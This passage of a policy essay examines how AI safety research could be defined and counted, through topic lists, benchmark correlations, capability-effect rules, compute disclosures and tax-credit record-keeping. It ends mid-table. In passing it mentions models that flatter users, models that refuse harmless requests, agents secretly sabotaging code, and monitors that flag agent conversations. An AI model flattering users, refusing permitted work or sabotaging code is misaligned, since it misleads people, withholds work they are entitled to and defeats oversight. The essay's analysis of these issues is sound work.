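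No legislature appears to have taken up the proposal. Axios reported that the group would press Republicans to include it in their 2025 budget package. The House tax proposal that May instead let companies deduct the cost of domestic research immediately, according to Engine's *Congress advances sweeping tax bills touching on R&D, AI, and more*, which mentions no special treatment for safety. A separate part of the package would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, according to MacKenzie's *Reconciliation Provision Would Preempt State AI Laws*. The proposal's lack of uptake is weak evidence about the merits of a topic list, since Congress ignores many proposals for reasons unrelated to their definitions.

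### South Korea's list of AI subjects

South Korea uses a list of AI subjects to award research tax credits, though mainly to promote the industry. Asia Business Daily's *Expanded AI Tax Benefits* (2025) describes a government plan from July 2025 that lists five subjects: generative AI, AI agents, advanced learning and inference, energy-efficient computing, and "human-centered AI", which helps people understand how an AI system makes decisions. Small companies get a credit of 40% to 50% of their research spending on them, and larger ones get 30% to 40%.

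Human-centered AI is the only subject on the list that is close to a safety subject. Work on it earns the same rate as work on the others, so a company gains no more from explaining an agent's decisions than from building a more powerful agent.

The government needed a new list because the old one was out of date. A study for the finance ministry, SeoulTech's *A Study on Rational Support Measures*, found that the rules covered groups of technologies such as language and visual understanding but did not reflect generative AI or agents. Companies could not be sure which of their work qualified. The study began in May 2025, two and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

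A list of safety subjects would probably go out of date just as quickly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 standard tests of AI safety and found that 170 covered only risks that researchers already understood. A list based on the same risks would omit work on new ones until someone revised it. A category for "other serious risks" could include that work, but inspectors would have to decide what belonged there, and the list would lose much of its simplicity.

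### How the Emerging Technology Observatory counts papers

Statisticians can use a topic definition with less at stake. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wanted to count published papers on AI safety but found no accepted definition, so it wrote its own. The definition covers research focused on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use.

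CSET staff tested the definition by using it to label papers as safety research or not, and revised it over several rounds. Labelling every paper by hand would have taken too long, so ETO wrote rules based on keywords and other clues, such as the year of publication. It kept the rules that agreed with the staff's labels on at least 74% of the papers they picked out. ETO used these rules to label a much larger set of papers, trained a classifier on the results, and checked the classifier against papers it had set aside. The classifier then sorted all the English-language AI papers in ETO's database.

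The 74% is a minimum for each rule, and the finished classifier could be more or less accurate than that. ETO describes its totals as estimates and its definition as deliberately broad.

The definition normally includes work on robustness, explainability, alignment, bias, monitoring, and testing systems where people use them. It normally excludes arguments about what fairness means, surveys of AI researchers, and the use of AI to address other safety problems, such as crime. Papers on public policy are less likely to count. General methods for making models more accurate or efficient probably do not count, even though accuracy can make a system more robust.

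ETO also leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, which Americans for Responsible Innovation includes. A $10 million privacy project could therefore earn a $2.5 million tax credit under one list while none of its papers count as safety research under the other. Both choices are reasonable, but the difference shows that a list replaces arguments about individual projects with arguments about which subjects to include.

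ETO's definition also sets conditions beyond its list of topics. Safety must be a paper's main subject, so a short impact assessment in a paper about something else does not count, and the link to safe use must be direct. These conditions exclude many weak cases, but applying them takes the kind of judgement that a list was supposed to avoid. They are also easier to apply to a finished paper than to a project a developer has just started.

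### The 2024 Safetywashing study

Even if people agreed on the safety subjects, progress on them might not differ much from general progress in AI. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this with benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, logic and medical knowledge. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, and they used it as each model's capabilities score.

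They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

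The table shows the highest and lowest correlations they reported for several subjects. In every case, a higher benchmark score means a safer model.

| Subject | Highest correlation with capability | Lowest correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | 79% (quality of conversation) | 62% (users' votes between two models) |
| Supervising AI on difficult tasks | 89% (questions about long texts) | 78% (graduate-level science questions) |
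| Ethics | 82% (recognising moral norms) | −67% (not just telling users what they want to hear) |
| Bias | 77% (questions whose answer is in the text) | −37% (questions that the text does not answer) |
| Resistance to attack | 82% (deliberately difficult language questions) | −43% (automated attempts to get harmful answers) |
| Lack of weapons-related knowledge | −81% (chemistry) | −88% (biology) |

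About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A developer could have raised its scores on these simply by training a larger model.

The differences within subjects are a bigger problem for a topic list. More capable models were better at recognising moral norms but more likely to flatter their users, and a list with an entry for "ethics" would count work on either. The two bias results in the table even come from the same benchmark, BBQ. It includes questions with clear answers as a comparison, since they mainly test reading, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported results on these questions as a measure of safety.

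The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Suppose one model gives every answer with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, and another does the same at 95%. Both are perfectly calibrated. But on the Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, the first gets 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, and the second gets 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. The second model scores better only because it answers more questions correctly. In the study, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy among chat models, while a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

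These results are good evidence that developers should not use a higher score on a safety benchmark as proof of safety work, but they are weaker evidence about the work itself. Expensive cars may have both better engines and better brakes, but an engineer who improves the brakes is still working on safety. Similarly, a high correlation between truthfulness scores and capability across models does not show that a particular truthfulness project made a model more capable.

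The correlations can also change. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study, notes that a well-known truthfulness test had tracked capability less closely among weaker models. It concludes that researchers should concentrate on problems that greater capability will not solve, which amounts to defining safety work by its relation to capability instead of by topic.

### What later studies found

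Later work supports the main finding but complicates it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and grouped the benchmarks by subject. For bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content, many of the correlations between benchmarks on the same subject were close to zero or negative. Models that did well on one bias benchmark, for example, often did not do well on the others, which suggests that these subjects are not coherent.

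The researchers also found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must say which of them is strong. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may have failed to notice that the text does not give the answer. Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations do not make the benchmarks bad, because a subject like bias may include several unrelated problems.

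Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. If a developer spent $10 million to make a model refuse more and another $10 million to make it refuse less, a topic list might count the whole $20 million as safety work. There is a case for counting both, since a good model should distinguish the two kinds of request, but fewer needless refusals are also a selling point.

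Research on AI agents suggests caution about all of these correlations. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) initially found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. One of the benchmarks had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge under the official scoring method, but only 0.16 when scored by how often models recognised harmless behaviour as harmless. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so their exact percentages may not be very reliable either, although the difference between −67% and 82% is probably too large to be due to chance.

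### Safety subjects that customers pay for

A subject describes the problem people are working on, and the same problem can cause harm in one setting and lost sales in another. For example, if a model gives a lawyer ten pages when she asked for a two-page summary, it has failed to follow her intent. A project to fix this is arguably about alignment, but it mostly improves the product. Ren and colleagues discuss the objection that much alignment research is "business alignment", which fits models to people's preferences about tasks such as writing code and editing copy.

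Scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on work that people cannot easily check, has the same problem. Suppose a developer spends $50 million on a model that finds mistakes in long chains of reasoning. The model could catch an AI agent that was secretly sabotaging the developer's code, but it could also be used to reward another model for correct mathematics, which the developer could then sell. Both uses are accurately described as "scalable oversight". According to Ren and colleagues, people increasingly used the term for work on mathematical performance, and often assumed that research was about safety because a safety team or a famous safety researcher had done it.

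Narrower subjects would reduce the overlap. "Detecting deliberate sabotage by AI agents" includes much less ordinary product work than "alignment" does. But a narrow list leaves out more real safety work, needs more frequent revision, and gives developers a stronger reason to describe their projects in the list's exact words.

A list would work better for breaking down a safety total than for deciding what goes into it. Suppose a developer reports $100 million of safety research: $45 million on training models to follow human preferences, $15 million on privacy, $15 million on bias, and $25 million on detecting sabotage and testing for dangerous capabilities. A reader who uses the tax proposal's list could accept the whole $100 million, while one who follows ETO would subtract privacy and get $85 million. Someone concerned only with catastrophic risks might count just the last $25 million.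 None of them could tell from the breakdown how much of the $45 million went mainly toward improving the product.

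## Counting work by its effect on capabilities

Another approach is to classify a project only by whether it makes AI systems more capable, regardless of its subject or the developer's reasons for it. If it does, the whole project counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes the systems safer. The $50 million model for finding mistakes in long chains of reasoning would be capabilities work under this rule, because the developer could use it to train a model that is better at mathematics.

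Counting work by its effect on capabilities makes most sense to people who want to slow AI development. A more efficient training method brings the next model closer whether its inventor wanted to prevent a catastrophe or make money, so a limit that exempted well-intentioned work would let much of the progress continue. Applying the rule also wouldn't require anyone to investigate motives.

Ren and colleagues had already applied the idea in 2024, when they judged safety benchmarks by how closely they tracked capabilities. In 2026 it became part of a debate about "pacing the frontier", or deliberately choosing how fast the most advanced AI improves. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". However, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani,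 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) says the trouble with pacing is that "no one knows what that means". One proposal is to limit the compute developers use for capabilities work, which requires a rule for what counts as capabilities work.

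Limiting compute would probably slow progress somewhat. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes the work of AI agents and compute is what researchers use to test their ideas. In this model, halving compute while labour stays the same cuts progress by about 27% (0.5^0.45 ≈ 0.73). The exponents are assumptions, but Tadepalli's main conclusion, that extra compute explains much of Anthropic's speed-up, does not depend on them.

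Developers could try to limit the results of training instead of classifying work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Models learn to write code and solve science problems in that stage, so a developer could presumably make a model much better at both without crossing the limit.

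### Westover and Sheffield's definition

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a definition for laws or voluntary commitments that restrict compute. They want it to meet three conditions. First, cutting the compute for "capabilities activities" should slow AI progress substantially. Second, the cut should still have this effect if companies change or redescribe their work to avoid the label. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities. For example, two experts might disagree about whether a new mix of training data will produce a better model but agree that the developer is experimenting with training data.

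A definition that counted everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three conditions. Westover and Sheffield think a more complicated definition may be worth the added complexity, because companies could then use their remaining compute to improve safety. They also want outsiders to have access to the models, since this spreads power and information about what the models can do.

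The definition excludes "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development" from the capabilities total. "Narrow" presumably means that the work would not also help to build better models. A study of whether one existing model sabotages code might qualify as narrow safety work, but a general method for training models to write better code probably would not, even if it also reduced sabotage. A new payment page for a chatbot would be narrow product development because it would not improve the model.

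Westover and Sheffield suggest cutting one or both of these exclusions if they make the definition too hard to apply. Without the first, a narrow study of sabotage would count as capabilities work, which would be an absurd description of it. But Westover and Sheffield do not intend the definition as a perfect measure of what improves capabilities, because they think the boundaries are too fuzzy for that.

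Supporters of a legal limit on capabilities work would rather count harmless work as "capabilities" than miss work that speeds up AI. Suppose a law limits capabilities work to 20 of a developer's 100 units of compute. If inspectors wrongly exempt 5 units of capabilities work, the developer can use 25 units for it, a quarter more than intended. If they wrongly include 5 units of other work, the developer has only 15 units left for real capabilities work. Progress is then slower than intended, but the law's supporters will mind that much less than the extra capabilities work. Safety researchers may object, however, if the 5 units were theirs and they now have to compete with model builders for compute under the limit.

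Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. This is sensible for a limit on compute, but not for a claim about safety spending in dollars, because a team of 20 theorists might cost $10 million a year and use almost no compute.

### Gan's model of safety and capability research

An economic model by Li Gan of Texas A&M University helps to explain why it matters whether safety research also advances capabilities. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The starting shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. The pace of progress is

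φ(F) × (xK)^ε

where F is the level of capability the developer has reached, φ(F) is how productive research is with models at that level, K is the total compute, and x is the share that goes to capability research. The exponent ε determines how strongly the pace responds to compute. If ε is 1/2, halving the share for capability research reduces the pace to 1/√2 of what it was, or about 71%.

Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later stage less dangerous. In one scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Capability research keeps its share of compute, so each new capability arrives on the same date as before. The percentages follow from Gan's assumptions about risk and are not forecasts.

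Gan also considers a regulator who must fix the shares before knowing how well safety research works. The regulator works out how far each possible rule could fall short of the best rule chosen with full knowledge, then picks the one with the smallest worst-case shortfall. Committing early does little harm if safety research does not advance capabilities. If it does, how well each rule performs depends on how much the research advances them, so a regulator who knew the size of this effect might have chosen different shares.

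The equation for the pace can show how much difference the overlap might make. Suppose a regulator requires a developer to cut capability research from 50% to 20% of its compute and raise safety research from 5% to 35%. If safety research has no effect on capabilities, the pace falls to √(20/50), or 63% of its previous level. But suppose half of all safety compute advances capabilities as much as ordinary capability research does. Then the effective share for capabilities falls from 52.5% to 37.5%, and the pace falls only to √(37.5/52.5), or about 85%. The slowdown is less than half of what the regulator intended, even though the developer followed the rule exactly.

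The figure of one half is invented, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of the real one. The example supports considering a project's effect on capabilities, but it is weaker support for excluding every project that advances them. Such projects can still produce safety knowledge, which a regulator would lose by discouraging them.

### Verified compute disclosures

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a developer could apply an effects rule to all its compute and publish the results as "verified compute allocation disclosures".

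The developer would first log every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log would include who owns it, which chips it uses and when, its code and data, any AI agent that started it, and any further jobs it starts. For customers' use of a model, the log would include the amount of text and whether any of it is used in training. The developer would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. For instance, an hour on a chip that does twice as much work as the standard chip would count as two hours.

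Next, people and AI models would sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work. Dean and Larsen count a job's compute as capabilities compute if the job has "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also improves safety. The main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and training more capable models. The company's own use of AI for these purposes also counts, so the capabilities total includes the compute an agent uses to write code for a training experiment.

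The developer would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, possible mistakes and estimated error rate. An outside auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen want the disclosure to carry legal liability as soon as possible, for example as part of the company's financial reports.

Their illustration compares a developer's compute before and after it shifts resources away from capabilities. Neither column describes a real company.

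| Use of compute | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capabilities total includes the customer use that feeds into training, so it falls from 66% to 20%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, and only 7 percentage points go to non-capabilities research. A developer that slows capabilities work therefore doesn't necessarily do much more safety research.

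Each report would also describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. This works well for checking large projects. If each choice is independent, a project that uses 10% of the non-capabilities compute has a 96% chance of appearing in a given report. One that uses 1% has only a 26% chance in each report, but would almost certainly appear within a year of fortnightly reports.

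The sample includes only projects that the developer classified as non-capabilities, so it would help outsiders find capabilities work wrongly left out of the capabilities total, but not safety work wrongly included in it. This suits the purpose of slowing AI down, but checking a claim about safety spending would require a sample of doubtful projects from both categories.

Dean and Larsen are not entirely consistent about how strict the rule should be. Their general test is "any positive capabilities effects", but they define non-capabilities research as having "minimal" effects on capabilities. Suppose a $10 million study of deception reveals a small bug in the training data, and fixing the bug makes the next model 0.1% cheaper to train. The "any" test would count the whole study as capabilities work, while the "minimal" definition could exclude it, which seems more reasonable. A literal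 reading of "any" might leave almost no safety research, since most of what people learn about how models work could help someone build a better one.

A developer that reports every two weeks also has to classify research before anyone knows its full effects. If safety researchers build a tool in January and engineers use it in June to speed up training, the January report may turn out to be wrong. The developer could correct the report later, but a limit on January's compute would have had to rely on a prediction of the tool's effects. Inspectors would probably judge work by the effects they normally expect from that kind of work, which brings back some of the problems of a topic list.

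Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method would not withstand strong incentives to misclassify work. They think additional checks could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of all compute, it is much smaller than the 64% for capabilities research but larger than the entire 4% for non-capabilities research. The disclosure could therefore be accurate enough to enforce a slowdown and still give little information about how much safety research a developer does.

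The proposal is also a quick first attempt. Larsen and Dean (2026) posted it on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a research group, and write that they are "not very confident in any given detail". It is not fully independent of the other November definition either, since Westover and Sheffield thank Larsen for comments on their draft.

### Anthropic's 6% estimate

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company chose to report compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said developers could use such figures, for example, to reserve compute for safety or to limit the share available to AI research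 agents.

EconoTimes does not explain how Anthropic separated safety work from other work, and the choice of rule could change the figure a lot. Suppose safety researchers use 6 of a developer's 100 units of research compute, but 4 of those 6 units go to work that also improves capabilities. Counting work by its aim gives a safety share of 6%, while a strict effects rule, which excludes work that also improves capabilities, gives 2%. If the 6% figure already came from a strict rule, the share based on aims would be higher.

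More detail is available on how Anthropic produced another estimate in the same disclosure, the share of its research that AI leads. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, explains that the company collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and organised them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Its model Claude then investigated how people did the tasks, and a separate instance of Claude rated how far AI had automated them. A developer could use a similar method to rate how each kind of task affects capabilities. Outsiders could at least argue about particular categories, which they cannot do with a single percentage.

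The percentage also depends on whether it is measured against all compute or only research compute. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, the shift raises non-capabilities research from 4% to 11% of all compute, less than a threefold increase. Its share of research compute rises more, about sixfold, from about 6% (4/68) to about 37% (11/30), because the developer also cuts its capabilities research.

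Anthropic warned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so its share of compute does not directly measure the effort put into it, IT之家 reports. At one developer, for example, safety work took up 20% of staff time but only 5% of compute.

Some safety work uses almost no compute. Each week, Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of agents' conversations for further checks, and about 50 of the most serious go to human reviewers. These reviewers may do some of the company's most important safety work, but their reading adds almost nothing to the compute total.

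A single week can also be unrepresentative. If a developer uses 6 of 100 units of research compute for safety and then starts a large training run that adds 100 units, the safety share falls to 3% without any cut in safety work. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down together, and plans to let independent evaluators monitor the figures from inside the company. Regular figures would be much more useful than the July estimate if the company kept the same classification rule.

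### Safety work that gets no credit

The effects rule gives no credit for some very useful safety work. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on a training method that halves how often a model lies to its users. The method also makes the model slightly better at programming, because the model stops claiming that faulty code works. Under a strict version of the rule, the whole $10 million counts as capabilities work. If the developer has already reached its limit on capabilities work, it may choose a less effective method that improves only honesty.

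Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* makes a broader case that supports this objection. It argues that some capabilities create major risks but others are helpful, and that the helpful ones in particular should be sped up. For example, a model that is better at checking other models' work is more capable, but may also make those models easier to control. A rule that treats all capabilities alike would restrict the helpful ones along with the risky ones.

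Westover and Sheffield accept that their definition will misclassify some work. They essentially argue that inspectors cannot reliably measure each project's real effect, and that exempting work that speeds up AI is the worse mistake. Dean and Larsen similarly consider the exact definition unimportant as long as developers cannot advance capabilities much with compute that is supposedly for other work.

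This is a fairly good reply if the only purpose is to limit compute. Classifying a project as capabilities work does not forbid it, and the developer in the illustration still has 19% of its compute for such research after the shift. It could spend all of that on projects that also improve safety, but it might not, because those projects would compete with experiments with larger expected commercial gains.

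The reply does not work for safety spending claims, because their purpose is to label spending as safety work. Under a strict rule, a developer that did a great deal of useful safety work would appear to have done very little. For example, the developer that reported $100 million of safety research included $45 million for training models to follow human preferences. A strict rule would exclude at least most of the $45 million, because models that follow preferences better are usually more useful, and it might exclude some of the rest. Some of the excluded money may have prevented serious harm.

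Work that does not improve capabilities is not necessarily safety work. The chatbot's payment page, for example, passes the effects test but does not make anyone safer. Another rule, such as the main-purpose test, is therefore needed to identify safety projects before the effects test is used to choose which of them belong in the strictest total.

A developer could apply the two rules in that order and publish both results. If $80 million of its research spending passed a main-purpose test for safety, and $30 million of that went to work that had little or no effect on capabilities, it would report the $30 million and the other $50 million on separate lines. A regulator trying to slow AI down could treat the $50 million as capabilities spending, while someone comparing developers' efforts to prevent harm could count it as safety spending.

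## What records can prove

A developer that publishes such totals needs evidence that each project is on the right line. Computers can record how many chip-hours a project used. It is much harder to show that nobody knew the answer when the project began, or that an engineer spent 40% of her year on it. It is probably hardest to show why a manager approved it.

Tax authorities want contemporaneous records, meaning documents made during the work rather than afterwards for the claim. Companies often reply that testimony and reasonable estimates should be enough, and some judges have partly agreed. PwC notes in *Substantiation for R&D Activities*, a guide for Australian companies, that time sheets and photographs can prove that work took place, but that it is harder to prove the work was research.

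### What companies have to file

The United States has made its research credit form more demanding. For tax years beginning after 2025, most companies that claim the credit must complete Section G of Form 6765, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025). A company lists its business components from highest to lowest research spending until it has covered 80% of the total or listed 50 components, and reports the rest as a single sum. For each listed component, it gives a name or code that matches its own books and separates researchers' wages from those of their direct supervisors and support staff. It also states how much of its total claim is for officers' wages. Companies with no more than $1.5 million of research costs and $50 million of average annual receipts are generally exempt.

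On an original return, a company does not have to describe what was uncertain or what experiments it ran. Section G therefore gives the IRS good information about where the money went but very little evidence that the work was research.

Companies that amend an old return to claim a refund have to explain more. Under the IRS's *Research credit claims (Section 41) on amended returns frequently asked questions*, they must describe the research activities for each component. Repeating the legal definitions is not enough, and until 10 January 2027 companies have 45 days to fix a deficient claim. The IRS used to require the names or job titles of the people who did each activity, and what each person sought to discover. It waived both requirements in June 2024, though it may still ask for this information if it examines the claim. The second requirement was the closest the IRS came to asking about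 purpose, and the information was presumably hard to reconstruct for hundreds of employees years later.

*Additional information you must submit before you claim*, from the UK tax authority HMRC, tells companies to describe the level of knowledge when a project started, the advance they wanted, the uncertainties they faced and how they tried to overcome them. A company with more than ten projects has to describe only enough of them to cover half of its costs, with a minimum of three. If that would take more than ten projects, it describes the ten largest.

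New claimants, and most companies that have not claimed for three years, must also notify HMRC that they intend to claim. They summarise their planned activities but do not have to provide evidence. Both requirements remained in place when HMRC began a trial of advance assurance in May 2026, according to ACCA's *Research and Development tax relief update*.

Canada's Form T661 comes closest to a laboratory report. *T4088*, the Canada Revenue Agency's guide to the form, gives companies up to 350 words to explain the uncertainty, 700 for the work and 350 for the advance. Companies describe their hypotheses, tests, results and conclusions in chronological order. They must also disclose whether the writer worked on the project, was another employee or was an outside consultant, and how they paid anyone who helped prepare the claim. These details help a reviewer judge how much weight to give a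 well-written description.

Australian companies register each research activity with the industry department before they claim tax relief, and state the hypothesis behind each core activity. In guidance on AI projects, the department said that a core activity must aim to solve a technical problem by testing a proposed solution through planned experiments (techpartner.news' *Govt issues guide on R&D Tax Incentive eligibility for AI-related work*). Australia also addresses purpose most directly. According to PwC, companies should keep records proving that the purpose of each core activity was to generate new knowledge.

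The US, Canada and the UK all limit how many projects a company describes. A company with 100 projects that cost $1 million each would list 50 of them separately on the US form, could initially describe only 20 in Canada, and would describe 10 in the UK. If AI developers described only their largest safety projects, they could put other work relabelled as safety in the small ones. An outsider should therefore be able to choose some of the small projects at random.

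| Document | When the company must file it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| US Form 6765 | With the tax return | The officer who signs the return |
| US refund claim | With the amended return | The officer who signs the amended return |
| UK advance notice | Within 6 months after the period its accounts cover | A named senior contact, such as a director |
| UK additional information form | Before the tax return, or earlier on the same day | A named company officer |
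| Canadian Form T661 | Within 18 months after the tax year | An authorised signing officer |
| Australian registration | Within 10 months after the income year | A person with authority to act for the company |

Every deadline falls after the end of the year in which people did the work. Even the UK's advance notice can come almost 18 months after a company's researchers began, since a company whose accounts cover 2024 could file it on 30 June 2025. The forms are therefore poor evidence of what anyone thought at the start of a project, and a company that faces an examination needs older documents to support its forms.

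### Claims that failed for lack of evidence

*Siemer Milling Company v. Commissioner* (2019) shows what can happen when those documents are missing. Siemer, a US flour producer, claimed the research credit for several projects, including work on wheat hybrids and heat-treated flour. The Tax Court denied the credit because it found too little evidence of a methodical plan in which staff tested a hypothesis, analysed the data, refined the hypothesis and tested it again.

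Siemer's staff may have run some real experiments, but years later a judge cannot easily tell an experiment from the routine adjustments that millers make. It might have helped if the staff had written a one-page plan, for example to heat flour to three temperatures for two lengths of time and compare the bacteria and baking quality of the six batches. With the dated results attached, the plan would have shown what the staff did not know and how they tried to find out.

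In *Little Sandy Coal*, the shipbuilder's wage figures for the tanker did not separate experiments from ordinary construction, and the court could not tell how designers and managers had divided their time among the 11 vessels. Brennan warned other companies that general descriptions of uncertainty, claims of novelty and arbitrary time estimates would not meet the 80% threshold.

This is a problem even for companies that keep time sheets. An entry such as "Tanker, 8 hours" is enough for payroll, but it does not show how many of those hours were research. An AI developer would have the same trouble if its engineers recorded only the name of the model they were working on.

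In *Moore v. Commissioner* (2023), a scoreboard company called Nevco had included its chief operating officer's pay in its research costs. The Tax Court accepted that he had helped to develop new products, but he had not documented his hours, and the court could not work out how much of his time he spent doing research or directly supervising it. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2024.

Executives' time is hard to classify because they often move between research and management in one meeting. The IRS counts only a researcher's immediate manager as a direct supervisor, and excludes higher-level managers even if they are qualified scientists. A similar rule would stop an AI developer from counting part of its chief executive's pay as safety spending just because she discusses safety with the head of research. She could still record any hours she spent running experiments.

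Australian companies have lost for similar reasons. Regfollower, a tax news service, cites the *Tier Toys* and *Ozone Manufacturing* cases, in which the companies had kept no records at the time and could not show that their spending went beyond normal business expenses.

### When an estimate is enough

Missing records do not always defeat a claim. In *United States v. McFerrin* (2009), the government tried to recover a tax refund for research from the owner of a Texas chemical business. The trial court ruled against him, but an appeals court sent the case back. It said that if he could prove the business had done qualifying research, the trial court should estimate the cost from testimony and other evidence, including what employees knew about the work.

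The appeals court relied on a rule from a 1930 case about George M. Cohan, a Broadway entertainer who had spent heavily on travel and entertainment without keeping accounts. Under that rule, a court may estimate an expense that a taxpayer clearly had, but may resolve doubts against the taxpayer if his poor records made the estimate necessary.

Suppose a company proves that five engineers, paid $1 million in total, ran qualifying experiments. They kept no time sheets, but their manager testifies credibly that experiments took between 40% and 70% of their time. A cautious judge might allow $400,000. This seems fairer than allowing nothing, and the company still has a reason to keep better records, because it may have lost up to $300,000.

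*McFerrin* does not help a company like Siemer, which failed to prove that it had done qualifying research. It also may not help someone like Nevco's executive, because the same appeals court held in *Shami v. Commissioner* (2014) that a judge need not make an estimate if the evidence provides no reasonable basis for one.

The order of proof in *McFerrin* would work well for safety spending claims. A developer would first have to show with records that a project existed, met the relevant test and had the stated aim. It could then estimate staff time, using the low end of any range. Misclassifying a $10 million project as safety work, or failing to count it, would put the total off by $10 million, whereas a 20% error in estimating its cost would put the total off by $2 million.

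### The burden on honest companies

Requiring records can be unfair to companies that do good research but take bad notes, and it may reward those that hire someone to describe ordinary work well. In 2001, the US Treasury issued a rule requiring companies to write down, before or early in a project, the main questions they wanted to answer. It dropped the rule after companies objected, and now requires only records detailed and usable enough to support the company's claim.

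The new US form has revived the argument. The accounting firm Grant Thornton notes that the IRS postponed Section G by a year after a long consultation. Hehle (2026), in *Section G Retires the Year-End R&D Credit Study*, warns that the spreadsheets and interviews most accounting firms rely on were not designed for Section G. Software companies see an opportunity, and CodeROI (2026) already advertises a product that generates project-level evidence automatically. Mondaq reports that the Canadian tax agency's consultations found strong demand for simpler documentation.

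The authorities reply that better information at the start saves everyone trouble later. The IRS says in *Required information for a valid research credit claim for refund* that it receives thousands of refund claims a year, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and examines a substantial number of them. It says more detail helps it decide which claims to pay immediately. The Canada Revenue Agency tells companies that a clear description may spare them a further review. It accepts that research can have taken place without detailed documents, particularly when the claimant is new, but it will probably reject work with no relevant evidence. According to ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, HMRC has no fixed expectation of how much a company should write about each project.

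This reply is persuasive for documents that researchers need anyway, such as test plans and results, but less so for descriptions that a company writes only for the tax authority. The disputes give limited support to the complaint about paperwork. Siemer and Nevco lacked basic evidence about what people did, and Phoenix Design Group lost despite its polished account of a six-stage design process. However, only a small fraction of claims reach court, so the judgments cannot show how many honest companies the paperwork deterred from claiming, or how many well-written but weak claims the authorities paid.

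Waiting until a claim is due may also make the evidence harder to assemble. Romine (2026) writes in *Spotting R&D Tax Credit Opportunities in Clients' Custom AI Projects* that, for AI projects, this is hardest once the year has closed. By then, researchers may have changed jobs or forgotten which of 30 training runs produced the answer.

The record-keeping burden on an AI developer would depend mostly on how it recorded staff time. If 1,000 researchers each spent ten minutes a week on time sheets for 48 weeks, that would take 8,000 hours a year. Writing records for 300 projects at three hours each would take 900 hours. The developer could instead ask researchers for rough monthly percentages. At two minutes per researcher each month, these would take 400 hours a year and would probably be accurate enough for most purposes.

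### A record for each safety project

A useful record could be short. The table lists eight fields, based on what tax authorities ask for and what the tests of safety work require.

| Field | Contents | When to write it | What a job log could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A code that matches the accounts, and the budget holder's name | Before the work starts | The code, if staff attach it to each job |
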